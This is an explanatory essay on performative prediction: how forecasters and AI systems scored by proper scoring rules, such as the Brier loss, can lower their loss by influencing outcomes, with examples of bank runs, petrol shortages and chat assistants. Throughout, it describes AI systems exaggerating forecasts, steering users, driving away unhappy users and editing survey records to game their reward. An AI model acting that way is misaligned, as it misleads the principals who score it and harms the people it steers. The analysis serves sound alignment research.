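# Performative prediction and AI systems that influence the outcomes they are scored on

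## Being scored on an outcome one can influence

A prediction is performative when making it changes the probability of the thing it predicts. For example, a navigation service predicts that a side road will be the fastest way out of a concert, and so many drivers take it that the road jams. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something by being spoken, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. Perdomo and colleagues brought it into machine learning in 2020, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the literature since then. The survey distinguishes performative prediction from Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The drivers leaving the concert cause the jam without trying to game any measure.

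Performativity creates an incentive problem once someone scores the prediction. A forecaster with some influence over an event can score well by understanding the event or by making it easier to predict. Any AI system whose score depends on later events can likewise improve its score by influencing them, even if it doesn't make forecasts.

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant that people consult about sleep, work and family. After two months of conversations, the users fill in a short survey on how they are doing, and their answers become the assistant's reward. The assistant could have affected those answers through what it told them.

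Suppose a forecaster publishes, every Thursday, the probability that petrol stations in a region will run dry over the weekend. On Monday, somebody compares the forecast with what happened. But some drivers use the forecast to decide whether to fill up on Friday.

In a third case, a firm is choosing which of two products to launch. It asks an AI adviser how likely each is to hit its sales target, then launches one and scores the adviser on its forecast for that product. Nobody finds out how the other would have sold. The adviser's answer is a conditional forecast, a set of forecasts with one for each action the firm might take, and it influences the outcome through the firm's choice.

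Economists use "principal" to mean the party that asks for a prediction and sets its score. The principals here are the company, whoever checks the petrol forecast on Monday, and the firm.

### Why anyone would score by outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output and receives a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. For chat assistants, the reward has often come from human approval, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their picks, and training makes the assistant more likely to give answers that the second model rates highly.

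Raters judge an answer as they read it, and people like to hear that they are right. Models trained on their ratings therefore tend to flatter and agree, which is known as sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that optimising Claude 2 harder against a model of human preferences increased some sycophantic features. More ratings may not help. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised case with unlimited rating data and exact optimisation, and traces sycophancy to the preferences themselves rather than to a failure to learn them. The approximations in real training could change the size of the effect, but they give no particular reason to expect it to disappear.

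Outcome-based feedback, which computes the reward from what later happens, looks like a natural check. A flattering answer can win the rating, but the bad result shows up afterwards. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the case in general terms. They call approval at the time of the answer "human prejudgement", and argue that it puts a ceiling on performance, since a system cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They would rather use "grounded" rewards such as resting heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide readings. People's reports count as grounded too, if they describe consequences: whether the cake tasted good, how tired the user felt after the exercise, how bad the headache still is. The assistant with the wellbeing survey is a system of this kind. (A reply titled *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment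 problem* strenuously disputes that the proposal shows how to make powerful agents care about human welfare.)

An experiment in a small setting supports the check. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation and a second on ratings given after the rater had also seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model stood in for the raters during training. The team then gave 200 people requirements, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had each person shop with one of the two chatbots. Satisfaction at the end of the conversation was about equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first chatbot and 3.69 for the second. Once buyers learned whether the item met the requirement, satisfaction fell to 2.65 for the first chatbot but was 3.71 for the second. The regret rate, which the team measured by letting buyers return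 the item, was 0.64 for the first and 0.23 for the second.

I would read this as good evidence that delayed judgement catches a certain kind of bad advice.

In this test, however, the chatbot's answers could not change whether the television had an 8K screen, and the simulated outcomes used in training came from a model that Liang and colleagues could keep separate from those answers. If a chatbot is scored on a survey about people's lives two months later, its answers may affect what the survey measures. Outcome-based feedback avoids scoring a system on judgements it can sway through flattery, but the system may be able to influence the outcomes instead.

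### The Brier loss and what it assumes

A specific score makes it easier to say exactly what a predictor gains by influencing the outcome. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the standard one for weather forecasters. He had seen that forecasters could get better marks by "playing the system", reporting whatever the marking scheme favoured rather than what they expected, and he wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way".

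For an event that either happens ($y = 1$) or does not ($y = 0$), the Brier loss of a stated probability $p$ is

$$(p - y)^2.$$

Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 for rain costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. (Brier added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his own figures are twice as large.)

A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she states 0.7. Stating 0.9 or 0.5 raises it to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. Whatever she believes, she minimizes her expected loss by reporting that belief. This would not hold if the loss were the absolute difference between $p$ and $y$, without squaring. She would then expect a loss of 0.42 from stating 0.7 and only 0.30 from claiming certainty, so the score would reward exaggeration.

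A score with Brier's property is called a proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a rule as proper if, whatever the forecaster believes, no other report has a lower expected loss than reporting that belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. The Brier loss is strictly proper.

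The definition assumes that the event's probability stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. John McCarthy, who according to Waghmare and Ziegel was the first to state the concept clearly, in 1956, listed this among his assumptions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes him as writing that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The assumption is harmless for forecasts of rain but may well be false for forecasts about petrol.

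### Error and unpredictability

Write $q$ for the true probability of the event. With probability $q$ it happens and the loss is $(1-p)^2$; otherwise the loss is $p^2$. The expected loss is therefore

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q.$$

Adding and subtracting $q^2$, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does in its version of the derivation, turns this into

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

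The first term is the forecaster's error, the squared difference between the stated probability and the true one. The second measures how unpredictable the event is. It is highest, at 0.25, when the true probability is 0.5, and falls to 0.09 at 0.9, about 0.01 at 0.99, and zero when the outcome is certain. The second term remains even if the forecaster always states the true probability, which is why *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns against taking zero as the score of a perfect forecast.

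Statistics texts usually treat the second term as something the forecaster cannot change. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) calls it irreducible uncertainty and notes that it does not depend on the prediction rule. That is correct as long as the forecast does not affect the event. A forecaster without influence can reduce only the error, by bringing $p$ closer to $q$.

The "true probability", however, is relative to what the forecaster can observe, a point that *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes formally. This matters later for telling skill from influence. In Brier's own example, it rained on three of ten occasions, so the best constant forecast was 0.3, with an average loss of 0.21. The actual forecasts had an average loss of about 0.095. The forecaster had not influenced the weather but could tell wet days from dry ones, so the days were fairly predictable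 to them. Better information lowers average unpredictability by revealing existing differences between cases, while influence lowers it by changing the cases, and both can produce the same score.

Back to the petrol stations. Say the chance of a shortage is 0.5 if nobody publishes anything alarming. A forecast of 0.9 that no driver ever saw would have an expected loss of 0.16 for error plus 0.25 for unpredictability, 0.41 in all. Publish it, and suppose that enough drivers rush to the pumps to raise the chance of a shortage to 0.9. The error is now zero, because $q$ has moved to meet $p$, and the unpredictability is 0.09. If publishing 0.5 would have left the chance at 0.5, that calmer forecast would have cost 0.25. So the alarming forecast cuts the expected loss by almost two thirds, with no better understanding of fuel supply, and the region is much more likely to run out of petrol. (Both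 published forecasts are accurate once their own effects count, which makes each of them a fixed point.)

Changing the scoring rule does not remove the second term. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the expected loss under any proper scoring rule is the sum of a divergence, which measures error, and an entropy, which depends only on the true probabilities. For the logarithmic score, another common choice, the entropy is Shannon's measure of uncertainty from information theory. Under a strictly proper rule, the entropy is strictly concave and therefore not constant, so an honest forecaster's expected loss is always lower at some true probabilities than at others. A forecaster that can influence the true probability can reduce its expected loss by moving it to one of those values.

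A recommendation system, like a forecaster of public events, can influence the outcomes it is scored on. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes one that is scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The system can raise its score by predicting better, by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. The paper uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learning system's data caused by the system's own behaviour. It also notes that an incentive can exist without a given learning algorithm ever responding to it.

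### Tampering, steering and helping

A better score through influence is not always a bad sign. It can come about in three quite different ways.

The system may falsify the measurement without changing the outcome itself. The petrol forecaster could alter the record of which stations ran dry, or the assistant could get access to the survey database and edit the answers.

The system may instead steer the outcome towards whatever scores well. The shortage is then real and the record accurate, but the score no longer measures what the principal cared about. The adviser could nudge the firm towards the product whose sales are easier to predict, even if that product sells poorly. An assistant could teach users to expect less of their lives, or drive away unhappy users so that they never take the survey.

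The system may instead change the outcome in the way the principal wanted. For example, users may report better sleep because the system's good advice helped them sleep better.

Falsifying and steering are hard to tell apart when the measuring instrument is a person. If the assistant cheers users up on the morning of the survey, it really changes their mood, but it also spoils the survey as a measure of the past two months. Krueger and colleagues count choosing news articles that manipulate users' interests as tampering with a reward signal, but it would be steering under the division used here, and there is no outside record to show which description is right.

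The principal's purpose distinguishes steering from helping, and an accuracy score doesn't measure it. The score can even penalize a system for helping. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. Suppose it puts the chance of a crash at 0.9, the driver brakes, and the chance falls to 0.02. The forecast's expected Brier loss is then about 0.79, nearly nine times the 0.09 it would have been if nobody had seen the forecast and the chance had stayed at 0.9.

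The same problem arises more slowly in schools. Kehrenberg and colleagues take an example from Kim and Perdomo, in which some US school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. If the help works, the pupils graduate and the predictions look wrong. A model refitted to those results, with no record of who received help, would learn to predict that such pupils will graduate, and the next group could lose the extra help.

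## Accurate forecasts, stable models and score-maximising models

The petrol shortage had two accurate forecasts, 0.5 and 0.9. Other events have only one accurate forecast, and some have none.

Write $f(p)$ for the probability of the event once the forecaster has published $p$. A fixed point is a forecast for which

$$f(p) = p.$$

A weather forecast does not affect the rain, so $f$ has the same value whatever the forecaster publishes, and that value is the only fixed point.

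An event can also have a single fixed point when the forecast does affect it. Suppose a traffic service publishes the chance of a jam on a bridge. The chance would be 80% if the service published zero, and it would fall by five points for every ten points added to the forecast, because more drivers would stay away. Publishing 80% would therefore lower the chance to 40%, and publishing 40% would lower it to 60%. The forecast matches the resulting chance only at about 53.3%.

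Suppose a health authority closes schools and cancels events whenever the published chance of a winter epidemic reaches 30%. The chance of an epidemic is 5% with these measures and 60% without them. A forecast of 30% or more triggers the measures and is then much too high, while a forecast below 30% leaves the schools open and is much too low. No published forecast can be accurate, even if the forecaster understands the disease and the authority perfectly.

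### When an accurate public forecast exists

Social scientists worried about this long before machine learning. In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the self-fulfilling prophecy, a forecast that comes true because people believe it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains why both possibilities are a problem for testing theories by their predictions. People's reactions to a forecast can make a false theory pass the test or a correct theory fail it.

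Two papers from 1954 gave a more optimistic answer. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani considered a market in which a forecaster publishes next season's price. Suppliers base their expectations partly on that forecast, and the actual price depends on what they then do. Herbert Simon considered election polls, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the trailing one. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome is bounded and depends continuously on the forecast.

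When the forecast is a single probability $p$, an accurate forecast exists if $f$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true probability jump. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the gap $f(p) - p$ is at least zero at $p = 0$ and at most zero at $p = 1$. If $f$ is continuous, the gap must therefore be zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1, and that forecast is accurate. This argument does not apply to the epidemic example because the true probability drops from 60% to 5% at the authority's threshold. If the authority tightened its measures gradually as the forecast rose, there would be an accurate forecast.

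Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in forecasting social events lies in getting the unpublished forecast right. Palacio-Vera objects that their forecaster must also know the whole function $f$, including how far suppliers will believe her, and each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

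The 1954 argument also doesn't establish how many accurate forecasts there are. There is exactly one if changing the forecast always moves the true probability by at most some fixed fraction, less than one, of that change (Banach's fixed-point theorem). In the bridge example the fraction is one half. Palacio-Vera's distinction between two kinds of people helps to show when there might be more than one accurate forecast. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam. In a population of hermits $f$ slopes downwards, so it can equal $p$ only once. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and with a population of trackers, several forecasts can be accurate. Palacio-Vera finds that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, she can make a correct public forecast even where no correct private one is possible.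 Her record of accurate forecasts is then poor evidence that she understands anything except how much people believe her.

A forecaster who insists on accuracy can't steer the outcome if there is only one fixed point, meaning only one forecast that would be accurate once its own effects are counted. If there are several, she determines which outcome occurs by choosing which of them to give.

### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

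Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with three fixed points. A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the paper publishes $p$, the chance of a run becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

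The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts is accurate if published. (The formula is an illustration and does not come from data on real banks.) The table gives the true chance of a run and the expected Brier loss for these forecasts and a few others.

| Published chance of a run | True chance after publication | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
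| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

At a fixed point the forecaster's error is zero, so only the unpredictability term $p(1-p)$ remains, and it is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. An accurate forecaster therefore gets the same expected score whether the bank probably survives or probably collapses. The depositors would care which forecast she published, but the score gives her no reason to choose the 10% one. If the upper fixed point were at 91% instead, its loss would be about 0.082, which would break the tie in favour of forecasting a run.

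She has good reason to avoid the middle fixed point, where the loss is 0.24. Oesterheld and colleagues show more generally that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring fixed point for a yes-or-no event is either the lowest or the highest.

The tie between 10% and 90% holds only as long as the forecaster restricts herself to accurate forecasts. If she simply wants the lowest expected loss, she should publish 100%. The true chance of a run is then 94.6%, so her forecast is wrong by 5.4 points, but the outcome has become so predictable that her loss falls to 0.054. The best she can do on the calm side is to publish about 3%, for a loss of 0.078. So in this example a forecaster who maximises her score overstates the danger and makes a run almost certain. (Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring forecast generally differs from every fixed point.)

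### Stable and optimal models

A deployed model usually makes predictions about many people, and its developers retrain it as new data arrive. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first version 2020) sets out the general theory for this case. In one of its examples, a bank predicts which loan applicants will default and charges those with a high predicted risk more interest. The higher payments make them more likely to default.

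Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map $\mathcal{D}$ assigns to each model the distribution of data that results from deploying it. For the bank, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ describes the applicants and their repayments when the bank lends according to model $\theta$. These can include changes in the applicants themselves, who may open or close credit lines to get a better assessment. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a case $Z$, the performative risk is its expected loss on the data that it produces:

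$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)].$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)],$$

which means that no other model would fit the data from its own deployment better. The test for stability holds the data fixed and varies the model. The test for optimality lets the data change with each model. For a single forecast under a strictly proper scoring rule, as Oesterheld and colleagues show, being stable is the same as being a fixed point.

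The bank could check whether its model is stable using only its own lending records. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to check whether the model is optimal, the bank would have to compare it with every alternative, each judged on the data that alternative would have produced. A system can therefore reach a stable model without knowing anything about its influence on people, but finding an optimal one requires learning how each model would affect them.

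Ordinary retraining looks for stable models. The developers deploy a model, collect the resulting data, fit the best model to those data, and repeat:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)].$$

For a single forecast with the Brier loss, this means publishing last round's true probability, so $p_{t+1} = f(p_t)$. If the newspaper in the bank-run example starts at 50%, its next forecasts are 47.6% and 44.6%, and they keep falling towards 10%. If it starts at 70%, the next two are 71.8% and 73.8%, and they keep rising towards 90%. A run becomes likely if the first forecast is above 60% and unlikely if it is below.

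Retraining of this kind treats the data as given at each step, so it never selects a forecast for its effect on depositors, which removes the incentive to steer them. The forecasts still affect depositors, however, and the newspaper's first guess determines whether there is a run on the bank. Someone who wanted to prevent a run would have to do so deliberately.

Retraining may also never settle. In the epidemic example, the forecast would alternate forever between 60% and 5% from one winter to the next, because a forecast of either figure leads to the other. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler version, in which the event is certain if the forecast is below one half and impossible otherwise. Retraining then produces forecasts of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

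### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues found a condition under which retraining must converge. It involves three quantities:

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. They measure the movement by the "earth mover's distance", the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
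- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model change.
- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from its best fit.

Retraining any two models, each on the data that it produces, multiplies the distance between them by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, this factor is below one, so repeated retraining leads to the same stable model from every starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most that factor.

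For a single forecast and the Brier loss, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the condition becomes $\varepsilon < 1$, meaning that the true probability must move less than the forecast does. This is the same condition that guaranteed a unique fixed point. The bridge forecast meets it, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and retraining from 80% gives 40%, 60%, 50%, 55%, converging to 53.3%. The bank-run forecast does not meet it, because around 60% a one-point change in the forecast moves the true chance by about 1.2 points.

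The condition is tight in the sense that dropping any one assumption can stop retraining from converging, and Perdomo and colleagues construct an example for each. In practice, the developers of a lending model would rarely know $\varepsilon$, because they would have to know how strongly borrowers respond to models they have never deployed.

A second result limits the distance between stable and optimal models. If $L_z$ is the most that the loss can change when the data move by one unit, then

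$$\lVert \theta_{\mathrm{PO}} - \theta_{\mathrm{PS}} \rVert \le \frac{2 L_z \varepsilon}{\gamma},$$

where $\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}$ is the optimal model. To see why, imagine replacing the stable model by the optimal one, at a distance $d$. On the stable model's data this raises the loss by at least $\gamma d^2/2$, because the stable model was the best fit. The optimal model can make up for that only by shifting the data, and the shift lowers the loss by at most $L_z \varepsilon d$. The gain has to cover the cost, so $d$ cannot exceed $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$. The bound therefore limits how far a model can profitably depart from the stable one for the sake of its influence. When the influence is weak, the best steering model must be close to a model that does not steer on purpose.

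### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and optimality with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Before each toss the forecaster sees a mark $X$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$. The model forecasts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, so a larger $\theta$ means more confident forecasts. The true probability of heads is

$$\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X.$$

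Here $\mu$ is the effect of the mark on the coin, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the forecast's influence. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal model has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the true chance of heads when the mark is $+1$ is $0.7 + 0.2\theta$. A model trained on tosses from before anyone published forecasts would have $\theta = 0.2$ and forecast 70%. Deploying it raises the true chance to 74%, so the retrained model forecasts 74%, the next one 74.8%, and the sequence approaches 75%. The stable model has $\theta = 0.25$ and forecasts 75%, which is exactly the true chance once it is deployed. Its expected Brier loss is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

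The optimal model has $\theta = 1/3$ and forecasts 83.3%. The true chance is then 76.7%, so the forecast is 6.7 points too high. Its expected loss is nevertheless lower, at 0.1833. The exaggeration adds 0.0044 to the loss as error, but it also makes the coin more lopsided, which lowers the unpredictability term from 0.1875 to 0.1789. (When the mark is $-1$ the forecasts are too low by the same amount, and the losses are the same.)

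The gain from steering is small here, roughly 2% of the loss. The gap between the two values of $\theta$ is 0.083, well inside this example's bound of 0.2. The steering is also easy to detect, because anyone who kept a record of the tosses would notice that heads came up only 76.7% of the time after a forecast of 83.3%. A record of outcomes would not reveal that a forecaster had steered the bank's depositors from the 10% fixed point to the 90% one, because both forecasts match what happens.

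### When retraining settles on the worst model

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable model can have the highest loss of any model, so the bound on the distance between stable and optimal models does not guarantee that a stable model has a fairly low loss. The paper compares a stable model to a member of an online echo chamber, who hears only confirmation and cannot tell how the same ideas would fare elsewhere.

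The counterexample is abstract, but its mathematics fits a trader whose purchases move the market. She takes a position $\theta$, the price changes by $z$, and she earns $\theta z$ minus a holding cost of $\theta^2/2$. Suppose her trading causes the whole price change, with $z = 0.75\theta$. She then earns $0.75\theta^2 - 0.5\theta^2 = 0.25\theta^2$, so any nonzero position is profitable and larger positions earn more.

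Now suppose she chooses each position by retraining. She assumes that the last price change will recur whatever she does, so her best position equals that price change. Starting from a position of 1, she moves to 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and eventually to zero. Her earnings fall from 0.25 to 0.14 to 0.08, and eventually to nothing. Zero is the only stable position and the least profitable one.

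In this family of examples, retraining converges to the worst point whenever $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$. (For the trader, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1.) The earlier bound still holds, but it is too wide in that range to rule out much, because the loss is highly sensitive to the data when positions can be large.

"Worst" here refers to the loss of whoever deploys the model. The trader's profits come from moving the price, and the other people in the market would presumably prefer her at zero. If she took her influence into account, she would be manipulating the market.

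Miller and colleagues take the perspective of a learner that wants a low loss, and regard repeated retraining as inadequate. They propose that the learner first estimate how the data respond to different models, then choose the model with the lowest estimated performative risk. They show that, given an additional assumption about the distribution map, $\varepsilon < \gamma/(2\beta)$ makes the performative risk convex, so a search that moves steadily downhill finds the best model. In some cases the risk is convex no matter how strong the influence is. One of their examples is an election-margin forecast that keeps voters at home.

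This kind of training can teach a system to influence outcomes and rewards it for doing so. Whether that is bad depends on the loss. With the Brier loss, a school district that minimised performative risk would favour models that make graduation more predictable. If the loss instead counted the pupils who fail to graduate, the same procedure would favour models that lead to more graduations, which is the influence the district wants.

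### Shaping the data and passing the tests

The 1954 argument required $f$ to be continuous and did not show how to find the fixed point. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes both limitations by letting the forecaster randomise. The forecaster only has to publish forecasts and observe the results, and does not need to know how people react.

Perdomo's method starts from existing algorithms for calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens on about 30% of the occasions when she forecasts 30%, and likewise for every other forecast. Multicalibration requires this within many groups as well, such as each school or age group. The algorithm forecasts one case at a time and uses its past errors on similar cases to correct the next forecast. After $n$ cases it has produced $n$ forecasting rules. For every new case, the final predictor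 picks one of these rules at random and uses its forecast. Perdomo proves that the predictor passes all the chosen tests up to an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, however abruptly people react to the forecasts.

Passing the tests is little evidence of whether the predictor has influenced anything, because the results look just as they would if nature had drawn them from the published probabilities. Perdomo notes that an observer might conclude from such data that the predictor has no influence and is simply very good.

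A predictor can be right on average and still score badly. In Perdomo's example, the true chance is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is accurate. A predictor that chooses at random between 50% and a very slightly higher number is right on average, and it passes every test that treats nearly identical forecasts alike. Its Brier loss is about 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50% and almost the highest possible in this example. A predictor that always forecasts zero makes the true chance 1% and has a loss of only 0.01, as does one that always forecasts 100%. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer the outcome.

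That conclusion follows if a low loss is what makes a predictor good, but the epidemic example suggests that accuracy and the effect on the public may matter too. Suppose the forecaster publishes 30% in about 55% of winters and 29.9% in the rest, chosen at random. The authority acts only in the first group, so an epidemic occurs in about 30% of all winters. Her forecasts are right on average, with a loss of 0.21. If she published 30% every winter, the authority would always act and an epidemic would occur only 5% of the time. Her forecast would be far too high, yet her loss would be 0.11, the lowest she can achieve. A false forecast has the lowest Brier loss in both the epidemic and the bank run, although it helps the public in the first case and brings down the bank in the second.

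An auditor who knew about the 30% threshold could easily expose the randomising forecaster by comparing winters with a forecast of 30% to winters with a forecast of 29.9%. Epidemics would occur in 5% of the first group and 60% of the second. Perdomo's negative example relies on tests that cannot separate such close forecasts, so it shows a weakness in standard accuracy checks more than it proves that no check could work. To design a better check, however, the auditor has to know something about how people respond to the forecasts.

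Testing a predictor on a small group first may not supply that knowledge. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when developers train a model on a sample of people and then deploy it to everyone, and both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate until its release. The paper derives limits on the resulting error and illustrates them with German employment records. Job centres there might use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, which helps people find work. The more people the centres assign to training because of the predictions, the weaker the guarantee that the model's performance will carry over to other job seekers.

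## Why proper scoring rules stop rewarding honest forecasts

In the bank-run and biased-coin examples, which both used the Brier loss, the forecaster got her best score by exaggerating. Some other proper scoring rules shrink the exaggeration for yes-or-no events, but they have other drawbacks. The problem affects all proper scoring rules because they make honest forecasting the best strategy only under McCarthy's assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the event.

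If a forecaster can influence the event she is predicting, its probability depends on the forecast she publishes, so "honest" needs a definition. Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes given that she has made it. This makes the honest forecasts the fixed points of the function from her published forecast to her resulting belief.

### Why every proper rule favours some outcomes

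Gneiting and Raftery (2007) found a formula that covers all proper scoring rules. It is about scores, where higher is better, so take the score to be minus the loss. A rule for a yes-or-no event is proper exactly when there is a convex function $G$, shaped like a bowl, such that a forecast of $p$ has the expected score

$$S(p,q) = G(p) + G'(p)\,(q-p)$$

when the true probability is $q$. The rule is strictly proper if the bowl has no straight stretches. For the Brier loss, $G(p) = -p(1-p)$, which is zero at both ends and $-0.25$ in the middle.

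The right-hand side is the height, at $q$, of the line that touches the bowl at $p$, so the forecaster chooses a line by choosing a forecast. Each line lies below the bowl except where it touches. If $q$ is fixed, she therefore does best with the line that touches at $q$, which means reporting her belief.

An honest forecaster's expected score is $G(q)$, where $q$ is the probability of the event and $G$ is a convex function. If she can influence $q$, she can raise her expected score by pushing it towards 0 or 1, where the outcome is nearly certain. The Brier loss rewards both extremes equally, but some other proper rules reward one more than the other, and so favour either causing the event or preventing it. The principal can't remove this incentive by making $G$ constant, because the curvature that makes some values of $q$ score higher than others also penalises misreporting. Without it,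 a false report would have the same expected score as an honest one.

The slope $G'(p)$ is also the forecaster's stake in the event, meaning her score if the event happens minus her score if it does not. For the Brier loss the stake is $2p-1$, so someone who has published 70% scores 0.40 more if the event happens than if it does not. Only a forecast of 50% leaves her with no stake. The stake is harmless when she forecasts rain, but it matters if she can influence the outcome.

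### An event with an honest forecast of 70%

Suppose a website publishes the chance that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. People prefer to back campaigns that look likely to succeed, so each point added to the forecast raises the true chance by $\alpha$ points. The only accurate forecast is 70%:

$$f(p) = 0.7 + \alpha\,(p - 0.7).$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the website minimizes its expected Brier loss by publishing 76.7%, which raises the true chance to 71.3%. With $\alpha = 0.4$, it minimizes the loss by publishing 100%, which raises the true chance to 82% and lowers the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.18.

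To derive the general formula, write $p^*$ for the fixed point and $d$ for the distance by which the forecast exceeds it. The true probability is $p^* + \alpha d$ and the forecaster's error is $(1-\alpha)d$. Adding the squared error to the unpredictability term gives

$$(1-\alpha)^2d^2 + (p^*+\alpha d)(1-p^*-\alpha d) = p^*(1-p^*) - \alpha(2p^*-1)\,d + (1-2\alpha)\,d^2.$$

The first term on the right is the loss from honesty. The second is the gain from exaggerating, which equals the forecaster's stake times the movement in the true probability. If $\alpha$ is below one half, the last term eventually outweighs this gain, and the loss is lowest at

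$$\hat p = p^* + \frac{\alpha\,(p^* - \tfrac12)}{1-2\alpha},$$

or at 0% or 100% if the formula goes beyond them. Put differently, the forecaster multiplies the fixed point's distance from 50% by $(1-\alpha)/(1-2\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 0.2$ the factor is 4/3, so 20 points become 26.7. (The biased coin follows the same formula, which took it from 75% to 83.3%.) If $\alpha$ is one half or more, the best forecast is always certainty, on whichever side of 50% the fixed point lies.

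| Influence $\alpha$ | Best-scoring forecast | True chance | Error in points | Expected loss (honest: 0.21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 |
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.3% | 2.3 | 0.210 |
| 0.2 | 76.7% | 71.3% | 5.3 | 0.207 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 | 0.201 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82% | 18 | 0.180 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 94% | 6 | 0.060 |

When its influence is weak, the website gains very little by exaggerating. At $\alpha = 0.2$, exaggerating cuts its loss by about 1% and misleads its readers by more than five points. The error is largest when influence is moderate. When influence is strong, the website still claims certainty, but its influence on the outcome makes that claim nearly true.

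The formula also applies to partly self-defeating forecasts. If each percentage point added to the forecast lowered the true chance by 0.2 points, the best-scoring forecast would be 67.1%. The forecaster would understate her confidence because a higher forecast would make the event less predictable.

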